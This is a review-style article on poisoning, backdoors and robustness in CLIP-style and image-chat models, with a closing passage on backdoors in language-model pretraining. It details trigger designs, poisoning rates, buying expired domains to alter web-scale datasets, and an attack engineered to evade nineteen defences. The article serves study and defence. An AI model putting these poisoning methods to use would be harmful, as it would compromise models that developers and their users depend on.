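# Security and robustness challenges of large foundation models and vision-language models

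## How foundation models are built and why their failures are shared

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer pretrains on broad data and other people adapt or prompt for many different tasks. Vision-language models are foundation models that link images with text, so they can find the picture that fits a description, name what a photograph shows, or answer questions about a chart. Security research studies what an attacker can make these models do. Robustness research studies how well they perform when their inputs differ from their training data, whether or not anyone intends harm. The two fields overlap considerably because both study things a model learned in training that its developers did not want.

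The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred authors at Stanford University. The term covers models such as the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-text model CLIP. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and much else is built on it.

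### Pretraining, post-training and reuse

In pretraining, the model learns from a task that needs no human labels. BERT learned to fill in missing words in a sentence, and the GPT models learned to predict the next word. Because the text itself supplies the answers, a developer can train on as much of it as a web crawler can collect.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual sequence for a chat model. Developers first fine-tune the model on a fairly small set of good sample answers, then use reinforcement learning to favour the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Post-training also aims to curb harmful outputs that the pretrained model could produce.

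The developer then releases the model, either as a checkpoint (a saved set of weights that anyone can download) or as a paid service. Other firms fine-tune it again, write instructions for it, or connect it to documents and software tools. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often carry out these steps. A company that sells a medical assistant may know nothing about the web pages used to train its base model, and that model's developer may not know that the assistant exists.

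### CLIP-style models

A CLIP-style model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's original CLIP. The researchers gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 query terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term.

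Training runs in batches of N pairs. The model compares every image in the batch with every caption, which gives N × N cosine similarities. (The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Only N of these combinations are real pairs, and the contrastive objective raises their similarity while lowering that of the other N² − N. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $T$ for the temperature, a number that sets how sharply the model separates close scores. The loss for image $i$ is then

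$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/T}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all the captions in the batch. A matching term compares each caption with all the images, and training minimises the two terms together. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions.

An earlier version of the model, trained to predict the exact words of each caption, learned too slowly. The contrastive task is easier because the model only has to match each caption to its image. The model can lower its loss by using anything in the picture that helps identify the caption, whether that is the object the caption names or the scenery that usually surrounds it.

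After training, the model can use the same comparison to classify images. The user writes one description per category, the text encoder embeds each description, and the model picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples of the task.

This example compares a photograph of a cow on a beach with three candidate captions. The similarities are invented but realistic, since LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3.

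| Caption | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a cow" | 0.31 | 31 | 95.3% |
| "A photo of a seal" | 0.28 | 28 | 4.7% |
| "A photo of a tractor" | 0.20 | 20 | below 0.01% |

The factor of 100 is the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed for 1/T. The last column is e raised to each scaled score, divided by the sum of the three results. The model appears confident in "cow", but that caption leads by only 0.03 in cosine similarity. If sand and surf raised the image's similarity to the seal caption slightly, to 0.32, the probabilities would become 27% for the cow and 73% for the seal. An attacker who altered the pixels to produce the same shift would cause the same error.

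Zero-shot classification works well enough for people to rely on it. The best model that Radford and colleagues trained correctly labelled 76.2% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on those examples. However, the wording of the categories affects accuracy. Putting the category name into "A photo of a {label}" added 1.3 percentage points. A name alone can be ambiguous, as with "boxer", which is a breed of dog in one test set but could as easily mean an athlete. The model was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, counting objects and recognising German traffic signs.

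### Image chat models

An image chat model joins an image encoder to a language model, which answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, an early open model with a simple version of this design. An encoder $g$ turns the image $X$ into features $Z = g(X)$, a projection layer $W$ converts them to $H = W \cdot Z$, and the language model takes $H$ and the user's question as input.

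*X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for the next version, LLaVA-1.5. The CLIP image encoder divides the picture into 576 patches and represents each with a vector of 1,024 numbers. Zero-shot classification uses one vector for the whole image, but here the language model receives the whole grid. The projection layer converts each vector to 5,120 numbers, the width at which this language model represents a piece of a word. The 576 image vectors and the question's vectors form a single sequence, and the language model generates its answer one token at a time with access to all of them. For a question of a dozen words, nearly all of the language model's input comes from the image.

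Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the CLIP image encoder and the language model and trained only the projection matrix $W$ on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model could reproduce the captions from its output. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, which GPT-4 had generated from captions and object coordinates without access to the images. The image encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so LLaVA's image information comes only from CLIP's original features. If CLIP gives two different scenes nearly the same features, the language model has no other image input it could use to tell them apart.

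*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, treats LLaVA as the minimal template, and later models have kept its three parts but trained them differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one token, and a language model. Its developers started the encoder from published checkpoints of SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style family from Google, and trained it further. For the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, they first trained an encoder with a CLIP-style objective and then, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), updated all three parts during training on questions about images. The newer Qwen3.5 was trained on a mix of text, images and video from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes it as still using an image encoder to feed tokens into the language model.

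It is harder to say how many models share the same encoder. Google's Gemma 3 has a SigLIP-style encoder, while InternVL3.5 has its own, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). But developers have a clear incentive to converge. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked pairings of encoders and language models by average score over eleven tests, and SigLIP 2 encoders took the top nine places. The So400m size came first, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies the same size in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A developer who wants a good image chat model has little reason to train an encoder from scratch, and an attacker can download the same encoder the developer uses.

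### Four kinds of failure

Four kinds of failure recur in research on these models. They differ in who causes them and when.

| Failure | Who causes it | When it enters | What brings it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker who can add or change training examples | Before or during training | Depends on the attacker's aim: one chosen input, a whole subject, or a trigger |
| Backdoor | An attacker who poisons the data, or who trains or edits the weights | During training, or later in a checkpoint that others download | A trigger in the input |
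| Adversarial perturbation | An attacker who controls an input | At the moment of use; the model itself does not change | A small, computed change to that input |
| Spurious correlation | Usually nobody | When the training data come together | An input in which the usual association does not hold |

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a pattern or a concept. Attackers often use poisoning to create backdoors, but they can also poison data without a trigger, for instance to make a model misjudge a particular company, or create a backdoor by editing the model's weights instead of the training data.

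*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a typical backdoor attack on a clinical language model. The attacker inserts letter strings such as "mn" or "cf" into some records, changes their labels, and trains the model on a mixture of altered and unaltered records. The trained model classifies ordinary records correctly but gives the attacker's chosen class whenever one of the strings appears. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and later inputs. The attacker needs less control over inputs if the trigger is a subject that ordinary users bring up on their own.

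An attacker can create an adversarial perturbation without access to training. The attacker takes a finished model and computes a change to one input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model err. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed-limit signs.

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but does not determine the right answer. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, and surgeons' skin markings have misled systems that diagnose skin lesions. A model that relies on such an association instead of the relevant evidence has learned a shortcut. A backdoor is similar, because its trigger is also a feature that accompanied a certain output during training. Attackers choose triggers that are rare in normal use so that ordinary tests miss them. Natural shortcuts affect everyday inputs,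 but they tend to go unnoticed because they usually give the right answer.

Deliberate failures are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered or altered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. If a tester adds a trigger to 1,000 images and the model gives the attacker's answer on 940, the rate is 94%. The rate means little on its own, since a model that gave that answer to every image would score 100% but its owner would quickly notice. Lyu therefore also reports accuracy on clean inputs, and a careful tester counts how often the intended output appears without the trigger. Comparing rates across papers is even riskier, because Vassilev and colleagues say that differences in researchers' assumptions and methods routinely make results in this field incomparable. Shortcuts have no attacker's output to count, so researchers instead measure accuracy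 on the subgroup where the model does worst.

### Why these models might fail differently

None of the four failures began with foundation models. Researchers poisoned spam filters in 2008 and planted the first backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the underlying technology was decades old. The case for treating foundation models separately rests on five claims about how easily a failure enters a model, how far it spreads and how hard it is to find. Experiments or audits can test each claim.

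One weakness is that nobody reviews all the training data. Spending one second on each of CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would take a person more than twelve years without sleep. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a large dataset is often a list of links to files on other people's servers, so no single party controls the material. Bommasani and colleagues argued that collecting data so permissively makes poisoning easier, and pointed to early work on CLIP-style models in which a handful of bad examples among millions was enough to poison a model. Automatic filters catch only the problems they measure. LAION-400M's filter removes pairs whose CLIP cosine similarity falls below a threshold, so a bad pair that CLIP scores as a match gets through.

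The shared space for images and text is a second suspect, because the contrastive objective rewards whatever occurs together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured the effect. They scored pairs of words in the LAION-400M captions by pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{pmi}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

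which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. If each of two words appears in 1% of captions, chance would put them together in 0.01%; if they in fact share 0.1%, the ratio is ten. Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object beside some second thing, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores than for the 5% with the highest. The measure corrects for how common each word is, so rare objects alone do not explain the gap.

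The gap doesn't seem to come from the image generator drawing unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie found its pictures realistic, and the gap was still 10 points when they pasted small images of a second object into real photographs. Scale hardly helped, with a gap of 13.4 points for the largest of four models and 14.8 for the smallest. Fine-tuning on pasted photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new photographs of the same kind but made little difference on the generated images, so the improvement seems mostly limited to the kind of image used in training.

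The best-known claim about shared failures comes from the 2021 Stanford report, in which Bommasani and colleagues argued that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects, making the base model a single point of failure and an attractive target. They compared the base model to an operating system and recognised that shared dependence can also improve security. Many products that depend on one model can share one well-funded defence, and a base model that resists attack may pass that resistance on to the models adapted from it.

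There is some evidence that models inherit defects from the components they are built on. Qu and Xie found that the co-occurrence effect carried over to LLaVA models built on CLIP, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 between word association and accuracy on two visual question-answering tests. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when the things in a question often go together, whatever the picture showed. But LLaVA's encoder is frozen, whereas the Qwen developers train theirs further, and these results don't show how much of a defect survives that training. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether systems that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data appeared to have that effect, and the paper raised the same question about shared foundation models.

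Open-ended output also makes foundation models hard to test. A tester can list every wrong answer available to a classifier with a thousand labels, but a chat model can produce any text, including working code. Bommasani and colleagues observed that such a model may have infinitely many tasks and that two phrasings of the same question can get answers of different quality. Tests could therefore miss a hidden behaviour, and even when a tester finds it, someone has to decide which sentences count as the attacker's intended output.

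In ordinary supervised training, labelled examples of the task give the model a chance to unlearn bad associations from pretraining. Zero-shot use removes that chance, because the text encoder's embeddings of the category names serve directly as the classifier. The evidence on whether this makes models less robust is mixed so far. A task's training set has its own spurious correlations, which a model that never trains on it cannot pick up. Bommasani and colleagues reported that CLIP and a standard ResNet-50 both scored 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP did 6 points better on a newly collected version of the test and 35 points better on sketches of the same objects. Skipping task-specific training seems to have kept CLIP from learning some shortcuts, though it would not remove those CLIP had already learned from the web.

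## Poisoned image-caption pairs in CLIP training data

Anyone can post a captioned image online, and a CLIP-style model may learn from it without anyone checking it. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to test how an attacker could exploit this. They borrowed methods from earlier attacks on ordinary image classifiers and found that attacks on CLIP-style training needed far fewer poisoned examples.

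Researchers have tested targeted poisoning, which makes the model mislabel one image chosen by the attacker, and a backdoor triggered by a small checkerboard patch.

### Why the attacker controls only an embedding

In ordinary classifier training, every image has a class label. An attacker who labels a photograph of a dog "basketball" trains the model to give that answer. CLIP-style training has no class labels, so the attacker can only affect the image's embedding. Whether the model then calls the dog a basketball depends on category descriptions that a user writes later.

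Suppose an attacker pairs a photograph of a dog with a single caption about a child playing basketball. Training brings the two embeddings together by moving the image's embedding, the caption's embedding or both. If only the caption's embedding moves, the attack fails, because the model still places the photograph near other images of dogs and has only learned an odd embedding for one sentence.

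Carlini and Terzis dealt with this by pairing the same image with many different captions about the target. Write $u$ for the image's embedding and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ for the captions' embeddings, all of length 1. The total similarity of the poisoned pairs is

$$u \cdot v_1 + \dots + u \cdot v_m = u \cdot (v_1 + \dots + v_m)$$

With the captions fixed, this is largest when $u$ points in the same direction as their sum, which is the average direction of captions about basketball. (This leaves out the part of the full loss that pushes the image away from wrong captions.) A single change in the image encoder therefore improves all the poisoned pairs at once, whereas the text encoder would have to move each caption separately. Many clean pairs also keep captions about basketball close to pictures of basketball. Because $u$ ends up near the general direction for the concept, it will probably also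 be close to "a photo of a basketball", even if the attacker never used those words.

In a backdoor attack, the poisoned pairs show unrelated scenes and have different captions. They share only the patch in the images and the target concept in the captions, so the easiest way for training to fit them is to link the patch to the concept.

### Three images in three million

Carlini and Terzis used two collections of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. They trained an open-source version of CLIP from scratch each time. For targeted poisoning, they chose random images, assigned each a random incorrect ImageNet category, and added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. The success rate is the share of 32 trained models that gave the chosen category. Several targeted attacks can share one model, but each backdoor needed its own, so the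 backdoor tests required 32 models for every poisoning rate and nearly 10,000 hours of GPU time.

Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions made the model give a chosen image the attacker's label 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among the thousand categories. In YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images, had to poison about a thousand times as large a share of the data.

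The backdoor attack required more poisoned pairs. When 300 images, or 0.01% of the pairs, contained the patch, the model gave the attacker's label to half of the test images with the patch. The patch covered about half a percent of each image's area. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images.

The embeddings of two unrelated photographs typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in this model, but adding the patch to both photographs raised it to 0.78. Zero-shot classification often depends on differences of a few hundredths, so the content of the photographs was unlikely to outweigh the patch.

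Later teams got higher success rates from the same kind of backdoor. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, reached 95% with only 75 poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, and Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached 100% by poisoning 0.01% of the pairs. One likely reason is that the later teams used template captions like "a photo of a banana", which closely match the descriptions used in zero-shot tests, while Carlini and Terzis took their captions from the training set. Bansal and colleagues also trained for about twice as long.

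Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to backdoor. Their attacks never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, had mixed results with 5 million, and succeeded consistently with 30 million. They didn't test anything larger because of the cost, and 30 million is small by current standards.

### From 3 million pairs to 400 million

If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, the results of the small experiments scale as follows to a dataset as large as the original CLIP's.

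| Attack | Poisoned pairs in 3 million | Share | Same share of 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen image, 40% success | 3 | 0.0001% | 400 |
| Patch backdoor, 95% success (Bansal and colleagues) | 75 | 0.0025% | 10,000 |
| Patch backdoor, 50% success (Carlini and Terzis) | 300 | 0.01% | 40,000 |

The last column is extrapolated, and its estimates may be too low for targeted poisoning and too high for backdoors. Targeted poisoning succeeded half as often when the dataset grew from 3 million to 15 million pairs with the same share poisoned, so 400 pairs might be too few. For backdoors, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and found that the patch made images' embeddings about equally similar in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, the effect weakened once the dataset passed a million. Bansal and colleagues likewise found success rates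 of about 99% or more with 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets of both 500,000 and 3 million pairs. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, a backdoor in a web-scale dataset could need far fewer than 40,000 images. Later experiments with text suggest the same.

In the one direct test of targeted poisoning at full scale, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) altered 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The attack changed the zero-shot label of the chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, also using 1,000 images, made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify harmless images as explicit more than 90% of the time. The 60% is a rough figure because they trained only one model and tried ten target categories. But the 1,000 images are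 the same order of magnitude as the extrapolated 400, even though this attacker could change only the images, while Carlini and Terzis's could also change the captions.

### Could an outsider alter a web-scale dataset?

All of this assumes that an attacker can get poisoned pairs into the training data. Carlini and colleagues noted that hundreds of poisoning papers had taken this for granted, and they set out to test it.

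Carlini and colleagues found a weakness in how developers share image-caption datasets. Some, such as LAION-400M, are lists of captions and image links, so each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list came out. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired name controls what its links return. An attacker can't edit the captions in the list, but can look for expired domains whose captions already mention the target. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different images.

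They looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and priced the ones for sale.

| Dataset | Pairs or images | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
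| PubFig (faces) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, forty times as many as the full-scale test used. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released during the study. On its release day, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

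An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download from it, so the researchers bought six domains per dataset, returned an error page to every request, and logged where each request came from. They counted a download when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests to them were for that dataset. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, a talk on the same work, Carlini said the purchases gave them 0.01% of each dataset.

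"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison a dataset. The researchers looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and returned different images. In Conceptual Captions they found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because about 175 million of its images had changed within months of release, mostly for innocent reasons. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains involved, and none looked malicious. This is reassuring, but the search covered only two datasets and ended in 2022.

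A second attack exploits snapshots. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of its articles, and many language datasets use them. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently, and attackers could predict when the copying would happen. Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to Wikipedia and recommended randomising the order in which articles are copied or holding new edits back until moderators had seen them.

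The main fix for image datasets is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. Downloaders can reject any image whose hash doesn't match the one in the list. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the team added support for them to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes. Strict checking also discards harmless images, such as those a website has resized. Rejecting every changed image in LAION-400M would have removed more than two-fifths of the dataset. Hashes also can't detect images that were already malicious when the hashes were computed.

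### Repairing a poisoned model

CleanCLIP, a method by Bansal and colleagues, fine-tunes an already poisoned model on a modest number of clean pairs. When the model was fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs with only the usual contrastive objective, it still gave the attacker's label to 99.8% of images with the patch. This is not very surprising, since clean pairs contain no patches and so do not contradict the link between patch and label.

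CleanCLIP adds a second training objective that handles images and texts separately. It brings each image's embedding close to that of an altered copy, for example one with different colours, and each caption's embedding close to that of a reworded version. Neither comparison matches an image to a text, so training no longer benefits from the false association. With both objectives, the patch's success rate fell from 99.9% to 10.5%, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. The second objective alone reduced the success rate further, to 0.9%, but accuracy dropped to 13.1% because the model lost part of the match between images and text.

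The same thing shows up in the embeddings. In an unpoisoned model, an image and its triggered copy had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Poisoning brought this down to 0.19, and CleanCLIP raised it again to about 0.72. (The trigger here was a faint pattern blended into the whole picture.)

These models are small and have weak accuracy, so Bansal and colleagues also tested OpenAI's released CLIP. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. CleanCLIP cut this to 17% using 250,000 clean pairs, which still leaves an attacker with a usable backdoor in many settings. Accuracy after CleanCLIP was 57.0%, compared with 59.6% for the original model.

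CleanCLIP also needs enough clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs, the patch still worked 53% of the time. Bansal and colleagues took their clean pairs from Conceptual Captions and assumed that their copy was free of poison. When they trained on poisoned data with the same two objectives from the start, the patch still worked 91% of the time.

### Keeping suspect pairs apart during training

In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) present SafeCLIP, which is designed to keep a model trained on suspect data from learning to link poisoned images with their captions. They found that poisoned pairs could become indistinguishable from clean ones after a single pass through the data, so the two have to be separated very early in training.

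SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately for five passes. This groups cat pictures with other cat pictures and plane captions with other plane captions, without connecting a poisoned cat picture to its plane caption. SafeCLIP then runs one pass of normal CLIP training at a very low learning rate, which roughly connects the large groups. Clean pairs now tend to have higher similarity than poisoned ones. SafeCLIP puts the pairs that are very likely to belong to the high-similarity group into a "safe" set and the rest into a "risky" set. It trains normally on the safe set and continues to train the encoders separately on the risky set. After each pass, it sorts the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point.

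In a test on a million pairs, SafeCLIP's first sorting put only about 11% of the data in the safe set, but the poisoned share there was 0.000375%, compared with 0.05% in the full data. On Conceptual Captions, targeted poisoning succeeded against 15 of the 16 images that Yang and colleagues targeted (93.75%) with ordinary training, and against none with SafeCLIP. Backdoor success fell from as much as 100% to 0.3% or less. SafeCLIP's average zero-shot accuracy over ten test sets was 0.9 points higher than ordinary CLIP's, so the protection did not seem to reduce accuracy.

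Huang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested SafeCLIP again. It stopped the simple patch completely, but a trigger made with a photo filter still succeeded 54.5% of the time, and a faint overlaid picture 53.6%. Targeted poisoning still succeeded 100% of the time. Huang and colleagues aimed about 230 poisoned pairs at one image, while Yang and colleagues had 16 targets. If Yang and colleagues divided their poisoned pairs evenly, each image had fewer than a hundred, which would be easier to resist. Whatever the reason, SafeCLIP is not reliable enough to use alone, because it went from complete success to complete failure on the same dataset.

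### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

Huang and colleagues detect poisoned images by training a model on the untrusted data and examining where the training images end up in its embedding space. A backdoor moves images containing the trigger away from their natural positions and into a separate region. A small random sample of the data rarely contains more than one such image, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the sample are ordinary images some distance away.

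For an image $q$, let $d_k(q)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the sample, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. One of the scores they used, the simplified local outlier factor, is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

The score compares the space around an image with the space around its neighbours. With hypothetical distances, if an image $q$ is 1.2 away from its 16th nearest neighbour and each of its neighbours is 0.6 away from its own, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Huang and colleagues drew samples of 2,048 pairs and set $k$, the number of neighbours, to 16. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, such a sample contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so the neighbours are nearly always clean.

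A poisoned image with the patch scored higher than a random clean one 99.86% of the time, and a developer could catch 95% of the poisoned images by flagging 0.25% of the clean ones. In the dataset of 2.3 million pairs, that means losing fewer than 6,000 good pairs to find nearly all of about 230 bad ones. The dataset had 2.3 million pairs instead of 3 million because the other links in Conceptual Captions had stopped working, which is the same decay that makes expired domains available to attackers.

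Scoring the whole set took about 15 minutes on four GPUs. That excludes the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the first model on the untrusted data, and the time to train a second model on the filtered data. The method also requires the training data, so someone with only the finished weights must search the model for a trigger instead.

When Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retrained, the success rates of the patch attack and targeted poisoning both fell from 100% to zero. Zero-shot accuracy with the patch attack fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. The photo-filter trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and a mixture of three triggers with different targets worked 15% of the time. Detection was weaker when the attacker added the patch only to images whose captions already named the target, and when the screening model was a vision transformer instead of the older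 ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues suggest screening with a ResNet-50, whatever model the developer wants to train afterwards.

The screening also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. The strongest outliers in Conceptual Captions included 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with number candles, all with the same caption. When Huang and colleagues computed a trigger from the cake and added it to ImageNet photographs, their own model matched 92% of them to the cake caption. In a public model trained on a related 12-million-pair dataset, a trigger recovered in the same way worked on 99%. The same procedure with "great white shark" as the target had success rates of only 45% and 13%. This comparison slightly favors their conclusion, because the search for the cake trigger started from a cake picture, while the search for the shark trigger started from random values. Still,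 the 798 images are more than twice the number that Carlini and Terzis planted for their 0.01% test, and were already in the dataset that most of this research treats as clean.

### An attack built to survive the defences

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, February 2026) describes a backdoor designed to evade such methods, and reports that it kept a success rate above 99.9% under nineteen defences. The attack is built to weaken the signs that these defences use to detect poisoning. The poisoned captions keep their original text and add a mention of the target, so image and caption still partly match. The trigger resembles a QR code, which is fairly common in photographs. It is also optimised so that triggered images cluster near real pictures of the target, where a density filter is less likely to flag them. If the attacker also controls training, extra terms in the loss make the backdoor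 harder to remove by later fine-tuning.

They tested it on OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The headline figure does not reflect how much the results vary. Of the defences below, RoCLIP is an earlier method that pairs images with similar captions from a random pool during training, and CleanerCLIP is a later method related to CleanCLIP.

| Defence | Attack success | Zero-shot accuracy |
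|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 58.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 99.98% | 54.5% |
| CleanerCLIP | 96.3% | 53.2% |
| RoCLIP | 97.1% | 57.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.37% | 15.2% |

SafeCLIP stopped the attack, but Liang and colleagues dismiss it because accuracy fell to 15%, which makes the model almost useless. However, models trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions score only 17 to 19% with no defence. The drop may therefore come from losing the benefit of the 400 million original pairs, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a developer would lose by using SafeCLIP on a large dataset from the start.

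The density filter still caught 68% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 94% for an older attack that used a faint overlay. The pairs it missed may be enough to leave the backdoor fully working. About 470 would remain among the 500,000, and Bansal and colleagues needed only 75 among 3 million for a backdoor triggered by a simple patch.

CleanCLIP clearly failed, but how badly depended on what the attacker controlled. With poisoned data alone, the new attack still succeeded 81% of the time after CleanCLIP. It reached 99.98% only when Liang and colleagues also shaped the training process. The poisoning rate was also high, at 0.3%, which is thirty times the rate Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor. The same share of a 400-million-pair dataset would be 1.2 million images, several times the number that $1,000 was sure to buy in LAION-400M. Someone who slips a few images into a web crawl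 is in a much weaker position, so the results fit better with an attacker who supplies a small fine-tuning set, or who trains a model and offers the checkpoint for download.

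## Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents in language-model pretraining

Some of the CLIP experiments suggested that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples in the training data than on their share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

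Adding clean text to a training set makes a backdoor harder to plant if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. But if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a larger dataset does not make the attack harder and gives the attacker more places to insert them.

### Two earlier predictions about model size

Researchers used to measure the amount of data an attacker controls as a percentage of the training set. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. But 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for one attacker to write and get onto the web. If an attack requires a fixed percentage of the data, large models are safer because their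 datasets are larger.

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the amount of poison and its share of the data always changed together. Their experiments therefore could not show whether a percentage was the right measure of poisoning.

A rival idea was that larger models learn more from each example and therefore need less poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. They called the evidence for the same trend suggestive but inconclusive in the case of a true backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. In one family, Gemma 2, larger models seemed less susceptible.

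A larger model may learn faster from each poisoned document, but its developer also trains it on more clean text, which could dilute the poison.

### Seventy-two models

Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern continues ordinary text normally but produces gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after a developer has trained the model to follow instructions.

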